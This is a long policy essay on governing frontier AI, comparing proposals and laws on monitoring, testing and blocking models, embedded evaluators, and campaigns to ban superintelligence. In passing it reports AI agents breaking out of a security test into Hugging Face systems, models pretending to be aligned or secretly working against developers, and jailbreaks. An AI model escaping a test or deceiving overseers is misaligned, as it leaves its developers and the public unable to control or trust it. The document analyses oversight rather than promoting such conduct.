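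The Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* in the same month. In the United States, the unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed treating AI the way the country treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, responsible for reviewing new models.

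| Proposal | See | Test | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Safety frameworks, risk reports every six months, serious incidents within 15 days | Independent evaluators, and eventually perhaps the government | New releases after specified violations; in extreme cases, access to models already released |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Safety plans, reports on new models, major incidents | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A release or use, but only if a federal judge agrees and the risk passes a high threshold |
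| Amodei's principles, November | Risk assessments that also cover internal training and use | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Training or deployment, if capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Safety frameworks, incidents, progress in automating AI research | CAISI, before release | Nothing |
| Commons committee, November | Incidents and near misses, evidence for safety claims | Independent evaluators with guaranteed access | High-risk training and testing, deployment, and services already running |
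| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Facilities and models, through federal examiners inside the companies | The same examiners, against official hazard levels | No stated power |
| American AI Security Act | Training information, safety tests and release plans | The NSA, for 30 to 60 days before release | Release, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |

OpenAI would make CAISI's tests compulsory once the agency had enough staff and expertise, but would let the developer decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded to them. The tests could still influence developers, because if one released a model against CAISI's published advice and a criminal then misused it as CAISI had predicted, the victims would have strong evidence of negligence. That influence depends on whether courts would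 hold the developer liable and whether the developer could pay. Victims of a biological attack would also much rather the release had been stopped than receive compensation.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency act on four kinds of violation: the developer failed to publish the required reports; its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. Anthropic also lists possible protections against heavy-handed regulators, such as making the agency go to court or forbidding it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

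Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement would give up much of the advantage of involving the state. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a terrorist group lacks the very knowledge that a new model supplies. If the developer and its evaluator have both rated the model safe, the agency could not act until one of them changed its mind. Anthropic presents this restriction as an option that lawmakers could drop or combine with others. There are good reasons to limit officials' discretion, including the fear that they would use it for political ends. Court review would be a better limit because the agency could still present its evidence.

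The October draft did choose court review, but set a high threshold for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts, the government could do so only if officials could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model. The kind of extortion that South Korean police investigated in 2026 would probably fall far below this threshold, so developers, victims and the police would still have to deal with it.

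Bullock thinks the gap between the draft and Amodei's essay reveals a lot about Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*, he agrees with many of the November principles but told readers to judge the company by its lobbying. It had lobbied for only one federal bill, which, in his view, did not attempt to enact any of those principles. Amodei promised in the essay to make passing such legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. A company can sincerely want rules and still prefer ones that burden it little, which is a reason for lawmakers to write their own.

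### What happens if the officials are late

A review before release needs a rule for what happens if officials do not finish on time. OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act would both let the developer release the model anyway. Khan observes that OpenAI's requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A government that wanted to weaken the law could cut the agency's budget.

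The opposite rule, under which a model must wait for as long as the agency needs, has drawbacks too. If the agency were understaffed, a hospital or software company might go without a tool that would have found the flaws in its systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to this approach. It would keep an advanced system off the market until its developer had shown compliance with a testing programme at the Department of Energy, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A compromise would let developers release most models when the deadline passed but allow the agency to ask a judge for more time if early tests had found something alarming.

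The tests may be the bigger obstacle. Khan notes that no agreed methods exist for measuring a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", a term on which many of its duties depend. Settling such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an attack serious enough to report.

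Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reject regulating models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, and they warn that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. Their objection is strongest for a model that might escape human control. For misuse, testers can give the model to skilled people and see how close it gets them to a working attack. If they succeed, the danger is real, but failure is weaker evidence of safety because other people may later find a better way to use the model.

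An agency with the power to block releases would have to act on this kind of incomplete evidence. That is a reason to make its orders temporary and open to appeal, as several of the proposals suggest, and to reassess models after release. The Commons committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment.

### The laws that already exist

The US government has no general statutory power to block a frontier model, and President Trump's June 2026 executive order provides only for voluntary testing. Several states have passed disclosure laws, and the European Union and China have gone further.

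| Law | See | Test | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and model reports; serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | No power to test | No power to block; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar documents; serious incidents within 72 hours | No power to test | No power to block; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
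| European Union: AI Act, with the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in force since August 2026 | Technical documents; serious incidents from the most capable models | The Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
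| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | Filings with the internet regulator; training data and algorithms on request | Security assessment before the launch of public services that can influence opinion | Authorities can hold up a launch by not accepting the filing, and can suspend a service |

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature dropped that ban in their final agreement, which brought the law closer to California's.

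China's authorities have had the power to stop a public service for longer than the others in the table, but they use it mainly against banned content, such as calls to subvert the state. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. They show that a government can make companies seek its approval before launch and still have an AI industry close behind the frontier, but they provide little evidence about whether such a system prevents the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons.

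The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a frontier model. It can ask a developer to withdraw a model after release, and fine one that refuses. But most frontier developers are American, so even if the Commission keeps a model out of the European market, a criminal elsewhere may still be able to use it, possibly to attack Europeans. A British regulator would have the same problem.

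For now, Britain has even less power than California over these models. British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block them, and developers work with AISI voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the rules while AISI supplies the technical evidence. The government has been more cautious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's four proposed safeguards for an international agreement include openness about risks and outside assessment, but no explicit power to stop a release, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

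### California's first year

Other states have copied SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn on it. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they largely decide what it contains.

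*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers may fix bad rules in place if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by producing evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind these to the state. In the year after the law passed, previously hypothetical risks were documented, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

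Verification seems to need the most work. Singer and colleagues say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. A state office that receives a report within 15 days can learn from an attack, and perhaps warn others, but it will rarely stop the attack.

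Compliance also does not guarantee safety. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on SB 53. It warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Federal lawmakers disagree about whether a national law should replace such state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues for a single national rule because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. ARI, its allies and Amodei want states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Khan warns that Congress can override state laws in a day, but the federal tests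 meant to replace them may take years to develop, and there could be no working rules in the meantime.

Before the November elections, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering government auditors and a role for federal courts when officials wanted to stop a release. Trump said existing powers were adequate. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the committee responsible, for federal standards and audits before release. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Democrats then won control of Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models.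 With a Republican still in the White House, it describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

### State ownership

A government that built frontier models itself would not need to ask companies what they were doing. It could keep the models under military security, choose who used them, and end a project whenever it wanted. This may appeal to people who see the models mainly as weapons.

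Dean Ball is skeptical of state ownership because the companies rely on foreign researchers and because of the cost to taxpayers. A secret state project would probably lose many of those researchers, who could work for a competitor abroad. Businesses also use the models as ordinary software, so a state monopoly would have to either withhold them from millions of legitimate users or run a very large software company.

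Public ownership would also leave nobody outside the project to check it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress separated the two tasks in 1974. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on its own model would be tempted, much as a private developer would, to decide that the model was safe enough.

### Models, uses or companies

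Any law that gives a government these powers must define what they apply to. Many rules start with a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Officials can check this number fairly easily, but it is a poor measure of danger because developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better if there were reliable tests for it.

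A law can instead regulate only how models are used. British law mostly works this way, and it places responsibility on the users of AI systems rather than their designers. This suits a bank that uses a model to assess loans, but it adds little protection against an extortionist, who is already breaking the law.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a third approach, which is to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. They suggested a possible threshold based on a company's spending on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. A few very large companies do most frontier development, so the rule would spare start-ups and university laboratories. It would also cover activities that are not specific to one model, such as protecting trained parameters from theft, vetting staff and using unreleased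 models inside the company. A rule that applied only when a model was released would not cover thefts before then.

Monitoring rules are easier to apply to companies, but a power to block releases has to apply to specific models, because few people would want to close a whole company over one dangerous release. Anthropic's framework combines company and model criteria. It covers developers that train models above its computing threshold and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending.

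Any threshold will leave some developers just below it. A company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt under Anthropic's figures, even if it had built the best hacking model in the world. Lowering the figures would cover that company but would also burden many harmless firms, and Khan warns that compulsory audits and tests can impose a cost on any start-up trying to reach the frontier. Lawmakers could keep the high threshold and let the agency cover a smaller developer when tests showed that its model was as dangerous as those of the big companies. To run those tests, the agency would need some right of access to companies that the law did not otherwise cover.

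## The case for independent examiners inside the companies

A right of access helps a regulator only if its staff understand what they find. Developers employ many of the people with this expertise but profit from the models they would be judging, while government testers, as Khan points out, lack much of it. A middle view would therefore have qualified outsiders do the checking. Those with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company are called embedded evaluators.

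Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that the White House accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator but leaves open who should pay the evaluators, how much they may see and whom they report to. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should be expert enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It also says they should be financially and operationally independent of the company, able to see how it trained its models and how its safeguards work, and free to publish.

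### Private regulators that compete

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would create a market in supervision. Ball compares AI to other technologies that a whole economy relies on, such as the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI developers should have similar protection if they accept oversight.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that Congress or a state legislature first set up a commission. Some members, such as the head of the federal standards agency, would serve because of their office, and politicians would appoint the rest. The commission would license private bodies that had shown technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. Each body would write its own safety standards and audit its clients against them every year.

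Developers could choose a body or stay out of the scheme. Those that joined and met the standards would get protection from tort claims, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A body could also withdraw the protection from a client that broke its rules.

Developers might choose the most lenient body, which Ball would discourage through collective punishment. If the commission found that a body had been negligent, for example by ignoring violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, since another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

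American banking shows that the danger is real. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency, and within a year it had to sell itself to a competitor. Congress later abolished that regulator. Ball's rule would have given the regulator's other clients more reason to worry about how it treated Countrywide. But the frontier industry has only a handful of companies, so if one body certified most of them, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare.

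### The comparison with banks

Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what its competitors did. In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

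US bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers and check samples of the bank's business. When they find a weakness, they can demand that the bank fix it, and their agency can impose penalties if the bank does not. Being on site continuously lets them see how the bank makes decisions and learn of warnings that never reach a final report. An examiner at an AI company might similarly learn that, before a model's launch, engineers had thought a filter was too weak.

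However, bank examiners work for the state. They have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get rotating teams of examiners and have had their processes examined for decades, while Anthropic has admitted six people. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

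Even examiners with legal powers can fail. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Embedded evaluators at AI companies can't order fixes, so their findings matter only if the company, the public or a government acts on them.

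### Examiners who can call in the government

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that the federal government cannot verify every model itself and should not try. Trahan wants it to accredit private organisations that work inside the companies and call in federal and state enforcers when a company falls short. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members in July 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

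The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, according to BillTrack50. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), this organisation could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

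The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model after a referral. PolicyRisk limits a final order to 90 days, with the option to renew it. This arrangement answers Khan's worry about staffing better than compulsory government tests do, because the examiners would already know the model when officials had to decide.

But the trigger for an emergency order comes late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification and has had Ball as a fellow, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. If a filter slowly got worse at catching extortionists, the government would probably never be able to issue an emergency order over it.

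The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's draft bill also gives evaluators a part in enforcement. The company's head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said an independent evaluator's assessment was meant to support the government's request when it asked a court to block a model.

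### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators get less access, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval before it can publish.

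OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research, Transluce and METR test AI models, and Goodfire develops tools for studying what happens inside them. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

| Evaluator | Scope | Control over publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Ongoing |
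| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve | One review, which may lead to more |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Short pilot |
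| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings | Short pilot |

All of these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI can let its pilots expire. Anthropic could presumably end METR's access too, although this would be embarrassing after Amodei's public commitment. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times calls for audits with continuous access that companies cannot withdraw, which would almost certainly require a law.

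### Seeing what the company allows

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-like access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the November agreements but thinks they fall well short of that promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

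Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It also describes an earlier investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers had only six days on site and so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

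Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An examiner's laptop with details of a developer's safeguards would be valuable to the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

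The terms have improved somewhat. In a pilot at OpenAI during the summer, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

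### Who pays the examiner

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has challenged METR's independence because of its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many supporters in AI safety. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* recounts a viral post's claim that wealth from Anthropic shares ultimately supports METR, but does not verify it.

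METR replies that it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. It is funded by donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free use of the models for testing, and could hardly do its work without that. Its staff may still share Anthropic's outlook, but that gives them less reason to hide bad news than a fee would, and people who think AI is very dangerous may even be too quick to find danger.

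Sacks also objects to a formal system of such examiners. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling one proposal a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that models would wait in line for their tests while China moved ahead. This is a reasonable objection to compulsory tests before release, but a weaker one to examiners already inside the company, who can work during training.

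Financial auditing shows what can happen when a company pays its own examiner. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

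Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

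Who controls the examiner's funding therefore seems to matter more than who provides it. Banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot punish a strict examiner by hiring another. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for evaluators assigned by a public body. Ball's plan and the FRONTIER Act instead rely on the threat of revoking a lax examiner's licence. METR is funded by donors and does not depend on the companies' fees, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which examiners to admit.

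### What examiners can learn about misuse

Most of the embedded evaluators are not studying misuse. OpenAI's four agreements mainly concern whether its models behave as the company intends. SecureBio's review does deal with weapons, but on the most restrictive terms Anthropic offers. Government bodies have also done some of this work. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had tested its safeguards against biological misuse with both agencies.

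An examiner inside the company could use its records to answer questions about misuse that outside testers cannot. The records should show how long a reported jailbreak went unfixed, how quickly staff closed a suspicious account, and whether managers loosened a filter after customers complained. They might also show that the company gave trusted access to an organisation it had barely checked.

The ban on access to customer data is a greater obstacle to studying misuse than to studying misalignment. A model's tendency to deceive can show up in the company's own tests, but the evidence of criminal use is in customers' conversations. An examiner who cannot read them has to rely on the company's count of the attacks it noticed, and cannot look for the ones it missed. The company could let examiners read a random sample with names removed, but conversations often reveal who wrote them even without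 names, so this would need strict rules.

Examiners can also pose as attackers. If they send 300 different dangerous requests and the safeguards stop every one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such requests get through. If criminals sent 50,000 similar requests in a year, up to 500 could still succeed. This estimate assumes that the criminals are no more inventive than the examiners, which is optimistic.

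Findings about misuse are also harder to publish, because a detailed report of a working jailbreak helps people commit crimes, while a report that a model lied to its developer seldom does. Redactions are therefore easier to justify, but they also give a company an excuse to hide an embarrassing failure. Under Trahan's bill, a verifier could take the full details to the Commerce Secretary if the danger were imminent. An evaluator with no such channel can only publish a warning that leaves out the evidence, so the public has to take the warning on trust.

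## Banning frontier models: the case for it and why it is thought unlikely

Evaluators, regulators and liability rules all let companies keep building frontier models. Some people would ban these models instead, because they expect warnings to come too late, after a company has built a dangerous one.

### Five things called a ban

The word "ban" covers at least five measures. A ban on one model or one service is a targeted ban. The other three measures in the table are general bans, because they apply to a whole class of models. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

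| What the law forbids | What stays legal | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One model | All other models | Delays attackers until another developer builds an equally capable model |
| One service in one country | The same service abroad | Can protect people from local misuse, but does little against attackers abroad |
| Publishing the parameters of powerful models | Models that run on a company's servers | Keeps safeguards attached to new models, but cannot recall older ones |
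| Training with more than a set amount of computation | Existing models and smaller new ones | Slows the growth of dangerous abilities, but leaves present ones in use |
| Building superintelligence | Everything short of it | Very little against present-day crime |

A ban on a particular model could build on limits that its developer has already set. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that models from Google and Anthropic were nearing the companies' own thresholds for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set and check such thresholds, just as food and drug makers do not have the final say on whether their products are safe.

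Governments have already blocked individual AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining more fully how it used data and giving people a way to object. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries restored access within weeks, after promises of stronger safeguards.

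These governments could act quickly because they already had laws on privacy and obscene material and the harm was visible in their own countries. They also used the blocks to win concessions from a company that wanted its customers back. A block would be much less useful against a criminal who attacks Indonesian banks from another country.

### The case for stopping

Nobody has proved that any safeguard works against every attacker. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observed that people could jailbreak the frontier models of the day fairly easily. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. An unreliable safeguard is hard to accept when its failure could lead to an engineered pandemic, which nobody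 can undo.

Rules that permit development also have to work every time. Suppose that each new generation of models brings a 2% chance of a catastrophe through misuse, even under good rules, and that developers release two generations a year. The figures are invented, but they show how small risks add up. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

A ban that ended the sequence early would avoid most of this risk. However, the calculation assumes that each generation carries the same risk, and the risk would fall if defences improved faster than attackers' tools.

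Rules may also fall behind the technology. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for a clear warning may wait too long. Once such a model exists, the government must control how people use it as well as what companies train, which requires more intrusive measures. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues on similar grounds that tests before release and export controls are far from enough.

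Most campaigners for a ban worry mainly about AI that escapes human control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a halt would also reduce misuse. However, it would prevent only some misuse. The blackmailers in South Korea, for example, used existing tools, which would have remained available under a ban on superintelligence or on large new training runs.

### The campaigns and the bills

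The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped create modern AI; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

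Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, wrote that the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". On this reading, it is closer to very strict licensing, in which developers must convince scientists and the public before proceeding. The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or who would enforce the prohibition until then.

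The institute's earlier campaign had little effect on the companies. In 2023 it published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause their most advanced training for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. One of them was Musk, who went on to found xAI.

Team Human, a campaign led by popular YouTube creators, asks for a global slowdown, which is milder than a ban. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* demands international agreements to bring this about, with governments tracking AI chips and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It also endorses the institute's statement. The creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026)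 notes that this is not a count of separate people or of signatures. It adds that a slowdown and a prohibition are different demands.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could be forcibly dissolved. The bill would do more about misuse than most proposals for a ban, because the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous AI abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

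In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill the same month to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its "precursors", the resources that could help build it. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek a global treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

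### What a treaty would require

Scher and colleagues describe in detail how a general ban would work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The upper limit is low by current standards. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is 20 times the limit. Companies could keep using models they had already trained but could not train another of that size.

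Coalition members would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones and prevent anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, a small group with 16 of them could reach 10^22 operations in a week and break the approval rule unnoticed, but it would need about two years to reach 10^24 and break the prohibition.

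The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to discover secret projects. If a country persisted, the coalition could use sanctions and eventually other means to disrupt the work. The halt could last for decades.

Scher and colleagues admit that a ban would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist, so they propose introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and steps to build confidence.

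### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

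The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which courts can enforce with injunctions as well as payments. The plaintiffs say the companies create a public nuisance, endanger computer systems and violate the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. They quote the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. To show that they were harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so a court may well hear this case.

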